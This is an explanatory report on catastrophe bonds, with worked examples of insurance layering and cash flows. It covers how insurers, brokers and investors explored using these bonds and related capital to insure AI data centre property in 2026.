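# Catastrophe bonds as insurance cover for AI data centres

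## How very large risks are insured and how a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond, or cat bond, is a bond whose investors lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. This money goes to the bond's sponsor, which is the insurer, reinsurer or company that wanted protection, and helps pay for the damage. Insurers have used such bonds since the mid-1990s, mainly against hurricanes and earthquakes. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that insurers and brokers were turning to these bonds, and to the hedge funds and other private investors who buy them, to help cover AI data centres too costly for ordinary insurance. The cover is for buildings, equipment and the income a site earns. Liability for what AI systems do is a separate line of insurance.

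### How insurers share one large property

The sole insurer of a site worth several billion dollars could lose years of profit in one fire. Owners of such sites therefore use a broker, who arranges cover from many insurers.

A hypothetical campus has four data halls. The buildings would cost $1 billion to replace and the chips, servers and cooling plant $2.5 billion, and a year's shutdown would cost the owner $500 million in income. The total insurable value, which is the full value of the property and income that insurers could cover, is therefore $4 billion. Because the halls stand well apart, the owner's engineers think the worst plausible single event is a tornado that wrecks one hall and damages a second. They estimate that this would cost $1.5 billion, which is the campus's maximum probable loss.

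Suppose the owner buys cover only up to the maximum probable loss, judging that nothing is likely to destroy all four halls at once. The owner bears the first $100 million of any loss and seeks cover for the next $1.4 billion, which is the programme's limit, or the most it will pay. Capacity is the total limit that insurers and reinsurers are willing to offer for the risk. Each insurer caps what it will risk at any one address, so capacity can fall short however much capital the industry holds. If the offers add up to $900 million, the programme is $500 million short.

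Brokers cut the limit into layers, slices of cover that each start paying at one loss amount (the attachment point) and stop at a higher one. A tornado that did $700 million of damage to the campus would fall on them like this:

| Slice of the loss | Starts at | Stops at | Share of a $700 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own share | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Lower layer | $100 million | $500 million | $400 million |
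| Middle layer | $500 million | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Top layer | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | nothing |

Several insurers share each layer by percentage. One that took 20% of the middle layer would owe $40 million here and could never owe more than $100 million. It would probably not bear all of the $40 million itself, since insurers buy reinsurance, which is insurance on part of their own risk. Under a proportional contract that passed on 70% of the policy, reinsurers would pay $28 million and the insurer $12 million. The other common form is excess of loss. *Insurance-Linked Securities Primer* (Carelus, 2018), a guide for US insurance regulators, defines it as reinsurance that pays only the claims above an agreed amount. Reinsurers also buy reinsurance, which is called retrocession. Dozens of companies can therefore share a loss at one campus, though a big reinsurer may cover several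 of the insurers at the same site.

An estimate of the maximum probable loss that is too low can leave the owner with a large uninsured loss. If a tornado hit three halls and did $3 billion of damage, the programme would pay its $1.4 billion and the owner would bear the other $1.6 billion. A bank that had lent the money for the campus might refuse that risk and ask for cover closer to the total insurable value. The site would then need a limit of up to $3.9 billion, which the market might not fill even if it could comfortably fill the $1.4 billion programme.

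### The parts of a catastrophe bond

A cat bond covers a layer with investors' money instead of an insurer's or reinsurer's own capital. Sponsors typically use cat bonds for the highest layers, where a payout is unlikely but would be large, according to *Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021), a primer from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. New sponsors in 2025 also mostly wanted to place the upper end of their cover in the cat bond market, a Swiss Re executive said in *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025).

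Suppose that one insurer agrees to insure the whole top layer of the invented campus, the $500 million of losses above $1 billion, provided that it can pass the risk on. The insurer becomes the sponsor of a bond and sets up a special-purpose company, which has legal authority to act as an insurer and no other business. Lawyers structure the company to be "bankruptcy remote", so that it would not fail if the sponsor did. The sponsor and the company then sign a reinsurance contract, under which the sponsor pays a yearly premium and the company pays up to $500 million if the defined event occurs.

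The company has no money yet, so it raises $500 million by selling bonds to investors. It places the proceeds in a collateral account with a trustee. The account holds safe assets that are easy to sell, such as US Treasury bills, money-market funds that invest in them, or notes from the World Bank.

Before the sale, a specialist modelling firm estimates how likely the bond is to lose money and how much investors should expect to lose. For natural disasters, the firm combines a simulation of the hazard with data on the insured properties and the policy terms. The firm needs the simulation because, as Braun and Kousky note, the worst disasters are too rare for past records alone to give a reliable figure. A structuring agent sets the terms of the bond, and lawyers write the offering document. Most cat bonds are sold under Rule 144A, a US rule that allows private sales of securities to large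 institutions, so they are often labelled "144A" in market statistics.

Investors receive a coupon that combines the return on the collateral with the premium the sponsor pays, which is called the risk premium or risk spread. The collateral return moves with short-term interest rates, so a rise in rates does little to lower the bond's value. The average term is three years, though a few bonds run for five. Some bonds cover single events, while others add up the losses from all events in a year and pay out once the total passes the attachment point.

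The trigger is the condition under which investors lose money. An indemnity trigger is based on the sponsor's actual losses, so if the insurer of the campus owes $200 million on its layer, the bond pays $200 million. A parametric trigger depends on a measurement, such as ground shaking or wind speed, passing a set level at a set place. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority used one in 2013, when it struggled to buy insurance after Hurricane Sandy flooded its subway. Its $200 million bond depended on the water level at tidal gauges, which the designers picked because high readings there correlated closely with flooding underground. Water could still enter a station while the gauge stayed just below the trigger level. The chance that a payout differs from the loss it was meant to cover is called basis risk. An industry loss trigger, which depends on all insurers' combined losses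 from an event, also carries basis risk.

If a cat bond's term passes without a trigger event, the company sells the collateral and repays investors in full. If the event occurs, the company sells as much collateral as it needs to pay the sponsor, and then owes investors that much less principal. Most payouts are either proportional or binary. A proportional payout rises with the loss until the principal runs out at the exhaustion point. With a binary payout, the whole sum usually goes to the sponsor as soon as losses reach the attachment point.

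### Following the cash in a $500 million bond

The example uses market averages as realistic rates. At the end of February 2026, the average risk spread was 5.25% a year, the return on collateral 3.66% and the expected loss 2.35%, according to Artemis (2026), a trade news service that tracks cat bonds. These averages come mostly from bonds covering US storms and earthquakes, and none come from bonds covering data centres. At these rates, the sponsor of the $500 million bond would pay a premium of $26.25 million a year. The collateral would earn $18.3 million, and investors would receive the sum of the two, a coupon of $44.55 million.

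The table shows the payments over three years, both without a disaster and with a tornado that causes a $1.2 billion loss at the end of the second year. That loss exceeds the top layer's attachment point by $200 million, so the bond pays the sponsor $200 million. In the third year, the coupon accrues only on the remaining $300 million of principal.

| $ million | No disaster | $1.2 billion loss after year 2 |
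|---|---|---|
| Investors pay in | 500.00 | 500.00 |
| Premium from sponsor, years 1 and 2 | 52.50 | 52.50 |
| Return on collateral, years 1 and 2 | 36.60 | 36.60 |
| Payout to sponsor | 0 | 200.00 |
| Premium from sponsor, year 3 | 26.25 | 15.75 |
| Return on collateral, year 3 | 18.30 | 10.98 |
| Principal that investors get back | 500.00 | 300.00 |
| Investors' gain or loss over the term | +133.65 | −84.17 |
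| Sponsor's payout minus its premiums | −78.75 | +131.75 |

The example leaves out what the sponsor pays modellers, lawyers and arrangers, and it assumes that the payout is immediate. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) estimates that with an indemnity trigger the money takes two to three years to arrive on average, because the underlying claims have to be settled and checked first.

Expected loss is the average share of the principal that a model predicts investors will lose each year. At 2.35%, it comes to $11.75 million on this bond. In most years investors lose nothing, but in a rare year they lose a great deal. For example, in 2025 Citizens, Florida's state-backed property insurer, sold a $450 million class of notes to cover hurricane losses. Aon's *ILS Annual Report* (2025) lists the modelled yearly chance of any loss as 1.72% and of a total loss as 1.42%. The expected loss,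 1.56%, falls between them because some storms would use up only part of the principal.

The market usually gauges a bond's price by its multiple, which is the yearly premium divided by the expected loss. In this example the multiple is 26.25 divided by 11.75, or about 2.2. The sponsor pays a little over two dollars for each dollar it can expect to recover, according to the model, and the excess compensates investors for the risk of losing $500 million. Multiples vary from bond to bond and year to year. *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (Evans, 2026) reported that spreads fell through October 2026 to their lowest level since 2017, so the premium in the example is on the high side for a bond sold late that year.

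A multiple is useful only if the expected loss is about right. William Dubinsky, chairman of Gallagher Securities, told Hintze that over the life of the market, the losses predicted in offering documents had roughly matched what sponsors recovered. Dubinsky follows the market professionally and has an interest in its reputation, and the record he described covers mostly natural disasters in places that modellers have studied for decades.

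An actual payout can depend on smaller details than a model's average. In November 2010 the insurer American Family sponsored a $100 million bond, issued by a company named Mariah Re, against severe thunderstorms and tornadoes across the United States. The bond was to pay one dollar for each dollar by which insurers' combined losses, as estimated by the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, passed $825 million. Investors received 6.25% a year on top of what the collateral earned. The following spring's tornado season was the deadliest and costliest on record to that date. According to the Chicago Fed, the estimate stood at $836.6 million by the end of October 2011, which would have cost investors $11.6 million. Four weeks later AIR Worldwide reclassified a Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro". Its method gave metropolitan losses more weight, so the estimate rose to $954.6 million without any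 further storm, and the investors lost the entire $100 million.

### What full collateral buys and what it costs

A reinsurer can pay a claim only if it has the money in the year of the disaster, when many of its other clients may also be claiming. A cat bond removes this risk for the sponsor because the full $500 million is in the collateral account before the cover begins. The investors cannot withdraw it during the term, and the special-purpose company has no other policyholders with a claim on it.

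This safety requires a dollar of capital for every dollar of cover. An ordinary reinsurer can hold less. For example, it might sell ten covers of $100 million each, with each cover having an independent 2% yearly chance of a full claim. Three or more claims would occur in the same year only about once in 1,160 years, so $200 million of capital would meet every claim in all other years. Ten cat bonds with the same limits would tie up $1 billion. The collateral earns investors a Treasury-like return, but they can't use it for anything else, and they expect payment for the risk to all of it.

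The saving disappears when the ten covers are not independent. If all ten insure the same stretch of Florida coast, one hurricane can trigger claims for the whole $1 billion. Braun and Kousky argue that this is normal in the highest layers of catastrophe cover. On their account, diversification no longer helps the reinsurer there, so it has to hold a dollar of capital against each dollar of exposure, as a bond does, and its shareholders often want a higher return on that dollar than cat bond investors do. The argument is good for peak hurricane risk but weaker for a fire at a single campus. Such a fire is unrelated to the weather in Florida, so a large reinsurer can treat it as one more independent risk and may need much less than a dollar of capital to back a dollar of cover.

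The collateral can also lose value. Until 2008, many deals relied on an investment bank to guarantee the value of the assets in the account through a contract called a total return swap. Lehman Brothers provided this guarantee for some of them, and when it failed in September 2008, the prices of those bonds collapsed. Nobody issued a new cat bond until early 2009. Sponsors have since relied mostly on Treasury money-market funds, which are much less risky. Investors still depend on the sponsor to keep paying its premiums.

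Investors can also back insurance through sidecars and collateralised reinsurance. A sidecar is a company through which investors take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and losses on a set of policies. If those policies brought in $100 million of premium and $60 million of claims, a sidecar with a 20% share would receive $20 million and pay out $12 million. A holder of a cat bond covering the same policies would lose nothing until claims reached the attachment point. Sidecars for property catastrophe risk usually hold enough collateral to meet at least a 1-in-200-year event, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Credit FAQ*, so the insurer still bears some risk that the money will run out. In collateralised reinsurance, investors back an ordinary reinsurance contract with cash but have no bond they can sell. These arrangements and cat bonds are all known as insurance-linked securities, or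 ILS.

### Where the market came from and how large it is

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and the Gulf Coast in August 1992 and caused $27 billion of damage, of which insurers covered $15.5 billion. Eight insurance companies failed. Reinsurers cut back on coastal risk, and prices rose. In 1994 the Northridge earthquake cost insurers $12.5 billion, far more than all the earthquake premiums they had collected in California in the previous 80 years. Insurers could see that a worse disaster might exhaust the capital of the whole reinsurance industry, while the bond and stock markets held many times more money than that. According to Artemis' *What is a catastrophe bond*, the first full 144A cat bond followed in late 1996.

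The market stayed small for a decade, averaging $1.2 billion of new bonds a year up to 2005. After Hurricane Katrina drained reinsurers' capital and pushed up their prices, sponsors issued $4.7 billion of bonds in 2006 and $7.1 billion in 2007. On both occasions, investors' money came in after a disaster had made ordinary reinsurance scarce and expensive. With data centres, the size of the sites is putting pressure on reinsurance before any comparable loss has occurred.

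In 2020, fund managers specialising in insurance-linked securities (ILS) held almost three quarters of outstanding cat bonds, chiefly on behalf of pension funds and other institutions. Reinsurers held 11% and multi-strategy funds 4%. Some accounts class the specialist funds as hedge funds, so estimates of the hedge fund share vary. Morningstar (2026) found that the ten largest cat bond funds hold 75% of all cat bond fund assets. The sponsor of a bond covering a new kind of risk therefore has to persuade a fairly small number of expert buyers.

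Some measures of the market's size include more than cat bonds, but the figures here count cat bonds alone. Sponsors issued a record $25.6 billion in 2025 and almost $18 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). By late November, Artemis' home page, *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, showed $22 billion issued for the year and $67.6 billion outstanding. Evans (2026), in *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026*, reported that the 144A part of the market was by then heading for a new annual record.

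Alternative capital is a wider measure that adds sidecars, collateralised reinsurance and similar contracts to the bonds. The broker Aon put it at $136 billion at the end of 2025, up 18% in a year, and Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026) linked the rise to hedge funds and institutional investors. Aon's *ILS Becomes ‘Foundational Reinsurance Capital’ as Sector Reaches New Heights* (2026) put the total at $144.5 billion by the end of June 2026, including $63.4 billion in cat bonds and an estimated $23 billion in sidecars. Estimates differ with the method. The broker Guy Carpenter and the rating agency AM Best counted $123 billion at the end of 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market* (2026). On any of these counts, these investors supply a minority of the industry's funds, since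 all reinsurance capital came to $790 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Aon figures reported in Wells's *Record $790bn reinsurance capital underpins softer mid-year renewals* (2026).

Totals of this size are a poor guide to how much investors would put behind one site. The average deal in the second quarter of 2026 was $236 million, less than half the size of the bond in the example, although the insurer State Farm raised $1.5 billion in a single transaction in May. By Aon's count, 90.1% of issuance in the year to June 2026 covered perils in North America, and 80.9% used indemnity triggers. Insurers were by far the largest group of sponsors, and companies outside insurance and government accounted for just 1.5%. One such company, the warehouse owner Prologis, sponsored a $95 million bond against US earthquakes in 2024.

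Every bond in the second quarter of 2026 covered only catastrophe risk, according to Artemis. Most holders of cat bonds would be unfamiliar with the risk of an electrical fire in one data hall. They would be more familiar with storm damage to data centres, because an indemnity bond on an insurer's whole portfolio covers any data centres in it. Harry White of Verisk, which compiles insurers' losses, writes in the same Artemis report that the average commercial claim from severe US thunderstorms rose from $7,000 in 1998–2005 to over $47,000 in 2021–2025. White attributes part of the increase to the spread of solar farms, data centres and other complex sites in states exposed to such storms.

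## What was reported in April 2026 and what has happened since

In early April 2026 the Financial Times reported plans for cat bonds that would cover only data centres, rather than covering them as part of an insurer's wider portfolio. Insurers were still discussing these bonds and had not sold any. By early December there was no public sign of a sale, but insurers and brokers had found other ways to add cover for data centres, some of which used investors' money.

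### The plans in the Financial Times report

The subheading of the Financial Times' *Insurers turn to catastrophe bonds to offload data centre risks* is more cautious than the headline, saying that the industry "explores raising capital from alternative investors" for very large AI projects. Other outlets soon repeated the story, not always as cautiously. *Insurers partner with hedge funds to mitigate AI data centre risks* (2026), a brief that the Indian brokerage Motilal Oswal published on 3 April, states that insurers "are creating catastrophe bonds". Three days later, Business Insurance's *Insurers turn to hedge funds to help cover data center risks* (2026) said they were only "considering" it.

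ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (2026) described the plans in more detail on 7 April. A bond could provide up to $1 billion of property damage cover for one data centre or a group of them. It would probably pay out after major natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Insurers were developing separate investment vehicles for cyberattacks and business interruption. The article does not name a sponsor, site or sale date.

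A bond of this kind would meet only part of the demand. According to ProgramBusiness, lenders to data centre projects want protection against fire, flooding, the loss of expensive chips, construction problems, cancelled projects and interruptions to power and water. If the $4 billion campus in the earlier example stood on a hurricane coast and had a bond on these terms, a hurricane that wrecked a hall could trigger a payout for the building and the chips inside it. One of the separate vehicles would have to cover the income lost during repairs. The bond would not pay out for an electrical fire in the same hall.

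Tornadoes may be another gap, since the examples in ProgramBusiness are earthquakes and hurricanes. Insurance Journal's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Insurance Risk* (2026) reports that more than 40% of US data centre capacity is in potentially significant tornado zones, based on Swiss Re's models. A sponsor could add tornadoes to the terms, as American Family did with its bond in 2010.

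A $1 billion bond would also be very large for this market. Of the 48 cat bonds that Artemis lists for April to June 2026, only State Farm's $1.5 billion deal was bigger, and the next largest was USAA's at $825 million. Both companies insure homes across the United States, so a single storm can damage only a fraction of them. Investors in a bond on one campus could lose the whole $1 billion from a direct hit, though that is much less likely than a storm somewhere in the country.

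Laurent Rousseau, head of global capital solutions at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, said that demand for insurance kept rising and that the industry would have to find new sources of capital to meet it. Rousseau thought a $1 billion data centre bond could yield at least two percentage points more than comparable government bonds, but warned that governments regard data centres as strategic assets, which could make them targets in unstable times. Joe Peiser, head of risk capital at the broker Aon, expected insurance-linked securities for data centres to play a key role in meeting the demand. Brokers earn fees for arranging such deals, so both executives had a commercial reason to promote the idea, but brokers also hear early what insurers and data centre owners are asking for.

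### Talks and a first treaty before April

In March, before the newspaper's report, Insurance Insider ILS's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer* reported that fund managers had discussed options with possible sponsors and brokers. The first conversations focused on catastrophe risk. One subject was how to value the buildings' contents, which matters more for a data centre than for most property. At the example campus, the chips, servers and cooling plant cost two and a half times as much as the buildings. Insurance Insider ILS lists modelling and business interruption as further obstacles.

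Guy Carpenter held a webinar on the subject the same month. Artemis' *Collateralized ILS, parametrics playing role in digital infrastructure risks* reported that Jeremy Goodman, Guy Carpenter's chief client and growth officer, said collateralised securities and parametric cover were already helping to protect against "correlated" power grid events, in which one failure cuts off many sites together. Investors' money was therefore reaching some data centre risks before the April report, though not through a dedicated cat bond.

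Ordinary reinsurance was further ahead. By early March Aon had placed what its chief executive, Greg Case, called the first treaty specific to data centres. Under a treaty, reinsurers cover a whole class of an insurer's policies, so the insurer does not have to negotiate reinsurance for each site. Artemis reported Case as saying that the treaty lined up as much as $5 billion of capital behind a single insurer, and that Aon was working with several others. That maximum is five times the largest bond under discussion in April, but it applies to an insurer's whole data centre business, and the amount available for any one campus could be much lower.

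### Forecasts in April

Dean Klisura, Guy Carpenter's chief executive, said on parent company Marsh's earnings call on 16 April that 50 data centre deals had been in the market for more than $7.5 billion of capital, according to Artemis' *Insurers mull leveraging third-party capital to write more data centre business* (2026). That is about $150 million a deal. In the remarks that Artemis quotes, Klisura does not specify how many of the deals had closed or what form they took, so the figure is a rough guide to demand and not a measure of the cover in place.

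Klisura mentioned cat bonds separately, as the newest development, saying that clients "now are talking about issuing cat bonds" and using outside investors' capital to insure more data centres. Klisura said they all wanted more of this business but needed more reinsurance before they could take it on. On this account, insurers would sponsor the bonds, which would let them offer larger limits to data centre owners.

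On the same call, Klisura described the property market as a drag on Guy Carpenter's growth, which is a reason a broker might want a new product. The firm's cat bond business, however, was doing well, with seven bonds arranged in the first quarter, its most in any quarter. Klisura did not connect any of them with data centres.

Four days later, John Seo, a co-founder of the cat bond fund manager Fermat Capital Management, said it was "very likely" that insurers, reinsurers and other organisations would use the bonds for data centres, according to Artemis' *‘Very likely’ cat bonds will be used to source risk capital*.

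Peiser gave a more specific forecast in a Bloomberg story that Insurance Journal republished on 23 April, saying that he expected the first data centre cat bond within 12 months and that the risk would come from a reinsurer's portfolio. A reinsurer takes a share of many insurers' policies, so it may hold part of the risk at dozens of campuses. It could sponsor a bond that covers storm and earthquake losses across all of them. Investors would then be much less exposed to losses at any one site than with a single-site bond, and the reinsurer could use the protection to accept more data centre business. Campus owners would benefit only indirectly, through any extra cover their insurers could then offer.

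Peiser also expected insurers and reinsurers to keep carrying most of the risk, with investors adding to the cover they could offer. The same story described a planned $1 billion sidecar from Euler ILS Partners, a fund manager. The firm's chief investment officer, Niklaus Hilti, called it the first insurance-linked product aimed specifically at data centres.

### Deals and products from spring to autumn

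The table lists the proposed bonds alongside the other arrangements that companies announced or planned in 2026. The amounts are not directly comparable because some apply to one site and others to an insurer's whole data centre business.

| Arrangement | News appeared | Amount | Form | Stage when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aon's treaty | By early March | Up to $5 billion | Reinsurance for one insurer | Placed |
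| Data centre cat bonds | April | Up to $1 billion each | Cat bond | Under discussion |
| Euler's fund | April | About $1 billion | Sidecar | Planned |
| CRC Group's product | Spring | Up to $500 million | Insurance, partly with ILS money | On offer |
| Zurich's quota share | August | $1 billion | Reinsurance for one insurer | Secured |
| Marsh's Stratus | August | Up to $10 billion per placement | Insurance exchange | Launched |

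CRC Group, a wholesale insurance business, added a data centre product to its Insurisk platform in the spring. The product is for owners, operators and developers, during construction and after a site opens. According to Artemis' *CRC Group leverages ILS capacity to support data center capabilities*, the capital comes from ordinary insurers, international reinsurers and alternative sources such as insurance-linked securities. Investors' money is therefore already backing data centre cover, but perhaps only on a small scale. The limit includes casualty insurance (liability to others) as well as property, and Artemis gives no figure for the investors' share.

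By June at least one trade journalist was sceptical about the bonds. Adler (2026) reported in *Data centre catastrophe bonds may not be the El Dorado* that the effort to create them had been compared to the search for the mythical city of gold.

Zurich then obtained its reinsurance without a dedicated bond. On 6 August it announced a quota share, a form of proportional reinsurance, for data centres (Evans, 2026, *Zurich secures $1bn data centre quota share*). Zurich was already familiar with the cat bond market, as its US business had sponsored a $150 million bond in April against several kinds of US disaster, according to the Artemis list. One likely attraction of a quota share is that it normally follows the terms of the insurer's own policies, so reinsurers would share the cost of an electrical fire as well as a hurricane.

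On 26 August, Marsh (2026) announced Stratus, an exchange through which US companies can seek up to $10 billion of property cover for operating data centres, including those abroad. This was the largest figure of the year. A sister facility, Nimbus, covers data centres under construction. Thirty capital providers take part in Stratus, both traditional insurers and alternative investors. Artemis' *Marsh to bring alternative capital into data centre risks* (2026) presents the exchange as a way to draw investors into a market where many executives expect a shortage of cover.

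Stratus participants examine each site and decide whether to support it, so the $10 billion is the most an owner could obtain if enough of them agreed. Unlike a cat bond's collateral, that money is not already committed. The example campus, with a total insurable value of $4 billion, is well within the limit, but its owner could still get less cover than it asked for. Marsh does not disclose how many of the 30 participants are alternative investors or how much they might contribute.

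In September, Swiss Re held a briefing on data centres at the reinsurance industry's annual meeting in Monte Carlo. Gianfranco Lot, its chief underwriting officer for property and casualty, said, "We haven't seen a lot of sidecars emanate yet, or specific infrastructure cat bonds." He thought such bonds could be a very interesting tool for investors but added that the economics had to work. Swiss Re was evaluating several possibilities, according to Artemis' *Data centre opportunity for ILS capital must be effective* (2026).

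Lot also said that so many data centres now needed cover that Swiss Re's insurer clients were moving them out of their general reinsurance and into separate treaties and vehicles. Lot welcomed this because it shows where the data centres are and how much risk has built up on each company's balance sheet. The change could also make a bond easier to build, because a reinsurer that holds data centres under separate treaties can give a modelling firm the list of sites and values needed to model a bond on its portfolio. Under a general property treaty, it may not know how many data centres it covers in one county.

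### Whether anyone had issued a data centre bond by December

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had issued a cat bond dedicated to data centres. The evidence is strongest for the first half of the year. In late April Peiser was still waiting for the first such bond, and Hilti thought that no insurance-linked product had yet targeted data centres. Nearly all the deals that Artemis tracked from April to June were for natural disasters such as storms, earthquakes, floods and wildfires.

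Four deals on the list are labelled "unknown property cat risks", and for three of them the sponsor is unknown too. Together the four raised $86.35 million. One of them may have covered data centres, but even if all four did, they would have supplied less than a tenth of the $1 billion that insurers were discussing for a single bond.

For the second half of the year, the evidence consists mostly of statements from people and publications that follow the market, such as Lot's remark in September. In late November, Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news* still described data centre cat bonds as "being discussed and designed", while other insurance-linked arrangements for data centres were already in use. The five newest bonds then on the Artemis home page ranged from $100 million to $475 million. None was labelled as a data centre bond, but the page shows only the issuer's name and the amount.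 Artemis is unlikely to have missed a large public bond of this type, which would have been a first for the market, but a small private one could have gone unnoticed.

The closest existing product is a cat bond for cloud outages. In 2026 Kaith Re privately placed $35 million of Cumulus Re notes, according to Artemis. The notes have a parametric trigger based on outages in cloud regions run by major US providers. They would not cover physical damage to a data centre.

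A general lack of investors' money cannot explain the delay, since spreads were low and Evans described a growing pipeline of new cat bonds in late November. Investors who compete for Florida hurricane risk may still hesitate over data centres. On 1 December, Willard (2026) reported in *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* that specialists in insurance-linked securities at a webinar held by the rating agency AM Best thought investors could take on the risk. They also thought that pricing and the concentration of value in few places remained problems. Peiser's forecast had almost five months left to run.

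## The main views on catastrophe bonds for data centres

Most people who have spoken publicly about catastrophe bonds for data centres agree that investors could carry some of the risk, but they disagree about how much the bonds are needed and how soon. John Seo of Fermat thinks lenders will insist on them. Swiss Re expects reinsurers to carry most of the risk, with investors providing extra capacity. Dinesh Pawar of the fund manager Twelve Securis would rather wait for a steady supply of deals. The broker Willis thinks many owners are seeking more cover than they need. Nearly all of these firms would gain or lose business depending on how the market develops.

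### Seo's argument that lenders will require bonds

Seo set out the argument in April at a webinar hosted by Fermat, according to Artemis. Coastal grids are overburdened, so developers increasingly build in the middle of the United States, where power is available. The new sites cost $20 billion to $30 billion each and are in the part of the country known for tornadoes. Developers borrow to build them, and the site is the only collateral the lender can seize if the borrower stops paying. A single tornado could therefore destroy both the borrower's income and the lender's security. Seo concludes that lenders will require catastrophe bonds before they lend on good terms. That conclusion depends on ordinary insurers and reinsurers being unable to supply enough cover, a point Seo does not argue in detail.

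Some of these steps are forecasts rather than facts. Developers do follow power. Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026) found that access to power drives their choice of site more than access to users does. They also tend to move inland, but not always to the tornado belt. Artemis reported that Jeremy Goodman of Guy Carpenter named Virginia and the Phoenix area as places where campuses cluster around limited power supplies.

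The price of $20 billion to $30 billion is right only for the largest campuses. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* gives the same range for the total insurable value of such sites. But Kelly Kinzer, Zurich's head of construction and surety, said in an interview republished by Carrier Management (2026) that the average data centre project in the insurer's portfolio is worth $3 billion, up from $150 million five years ago. In March Guy Carpenter was tracking more than 1,500 projects worldwide, and Goodman said that more than 50 of them exceeded $7.5 billion. Dean Klisura probably meant the same projects when he mentioned 50 deals and $7.5 billion in April. If so, each of them cost more than $7.5 billion, and the average of $150 million a deal that his wording suggested is far too low.

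Seo's point about collateral applies to only some loans. According to Swiss Re Institute, recent loans for very large data centres have relied on guarantees from the companies behind the projects, in some cases Meta, Google or Nvidia. If a tornado destroyed one of those sites, the lender might still have a claim on one of the world's richest companies.

The claim that one tornado could destroy a $30 billion facility is an estimate. Tornadoes cut narrow paths, and a campus of that value usually has many buildings. At the example campus, the engineers expected the worst plausible tornado to wreck one of the four halls and damage a second. The estimate for a real site depends on the spacing and strength of its buildings.

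Lenders are already demanding more insurance. In March, Business Recorder's *Demand and risks for global data centre insurance growing* cited Swiss Re as saying that lenders were pressing for limits equal to the full cost of construction. Kinzer has also seen this pressure and links it to private credit funds, which have taken over some lending from banks. Mike Kolodner, who leads Marsh's US energy and power business, said at Guy Carpenter's March webinar that "without insurance there is no financing."

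Whether these demands will lead to cat bonds is still uncertain, however. Lenders want to be sure that a claim will be paid and have little reason to care who pays it. The cash in a bond's collateral account would appeal to them, but so would a promise from a highly rated reinsurer. Bonds alone could not meet the demand at the largest sites. Full cover for a $30 billion campus would equal 44% of all cat bonds outstanding in late November, so a bond would more plausibly fill a gap in a larger programme. Seo put the odds at "better than a 50-50 chance" early in the webinar and called the bonds "very likely" by the end.

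Fermat's business is investing in cat bonds, so it would benefit from new supply, particularly while spreads are low. Seo also knows the buyers' side well. In the webinar, Seo recalled that the US cat bond market once had no exposure to Texas, which is now its second-largest exposure, ahead of California in fourth place. Investors have therefore followed insured property inland once before.

### What Guy Carpenter and Aon argue

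The two brokers argue for outside capital in general, a broader case than Seo's. Klisura told analysts early in 2026 that no insurer would put up billions of dollars for a single location, according to Artemis' *Securitization critical to meet data centre opportunity risk capital needs*. Klisura called outside investors "critical" but named sidecars as the vehicle, and did not mention cat bonds until April.

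Goodman thought the difficulty was in arranging capital well, rather than in a shortage of it. Reinsurers had more than $650 billion of capital when Goodman spoke in March, about $125 billion of it from alternative sources. Brokers usually build a separate insurance programme for each campus. Goodman would prefer to group many campuses in one portfolio, pool or mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Investors could then back the whole group through collateralised reinsurance instead of depending on one site.

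In Artemis' *Digital infrastructure expansion requires push in ILS and ART solutions*, Aon argues that data centres are growing faster than ordinary insurance capacity and that the shortage now affects whether banks will lend. Aon thinks the shortage at very large sites will persist as insurance prices rise and fall, including during the current fall, which buyers might hope will bring more cover.

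In other statements, Aon's view is closer to Swiss Re's. In its report on reinsurance renewals, Aon says that investors should "complement traditional reinsurance capacity" in the higher layers (covered in Artemis' *Global data center expansion presents clear role for ILS and capital markets*, 2026). Richard Pennay, chief executive of Aon Securities, told Insurance Insider ILS that covering a portfolio was more efficient in the short term than covering a single data centre.

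Aon and Guy Carpenter would both earn fees from the bonds. Aon Securities arranges them, as does Guy Carpenter's investment banking unit, GC Securities, which placed the Photon Re bond described in Artemis' *Photon Re cat bond a 'natural evolution' of Lumen Re’s risk-transfer strategy*. But the brokers also earn fees from ordinary reinsurance, including Aon's $5 billion treaty, so the deals they need don't have to be bonds.

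Kinzer's support may carry more weight because an insurer such as Zurich would pay for the protection. Kinzer expects talks about selling data centre risk to investors to become "more and more necessary", but says the market is "not there today".

### Swiss Re and S&P expect reinsurers to carry most of the risk

Swiss Re Institute, the reinsurer's research arm, disputes that the insurance industry lacks money. It thinks capital will arrive if returns are good enough, but that insurers will not commit much of it to a site they do not understand. They need to estimate the losses, spread them among unrelated risks, survive the worst case and charge a sustainable price. In the Institute's account, AI data centres make all four conditions hard to meet, while earlier new risks usually failed only one or two. Nuclear power, for example, could produce a loss too large for private insurers, and governments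 agreed to cover part of it.

The Institute's remedy relies mostly on engineering evidence. Few of the new campuses have been running long enough to produce a useful record of claims, so insurers can instead study site surveys, test results and equipment data. As they learn more, they should be willing to offer larger limits. Many insurers would share each layer of a programme, and reinsurers would take on part of their risk.

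Gianfranco Lot of Swiss Re said in September that there was "just not enough insurance capacity out there", according to Artemis. This is compatible with the industry having plenty of capital, which does not guarantee enough capacity at one address. Lot's main point was that reinsurers already carry 80% to 85% of large peak risks. They have the engineers and the contracts with insurers, and can cover an electrical fire as easily as a storm. A new class of investor would have to build much of this.

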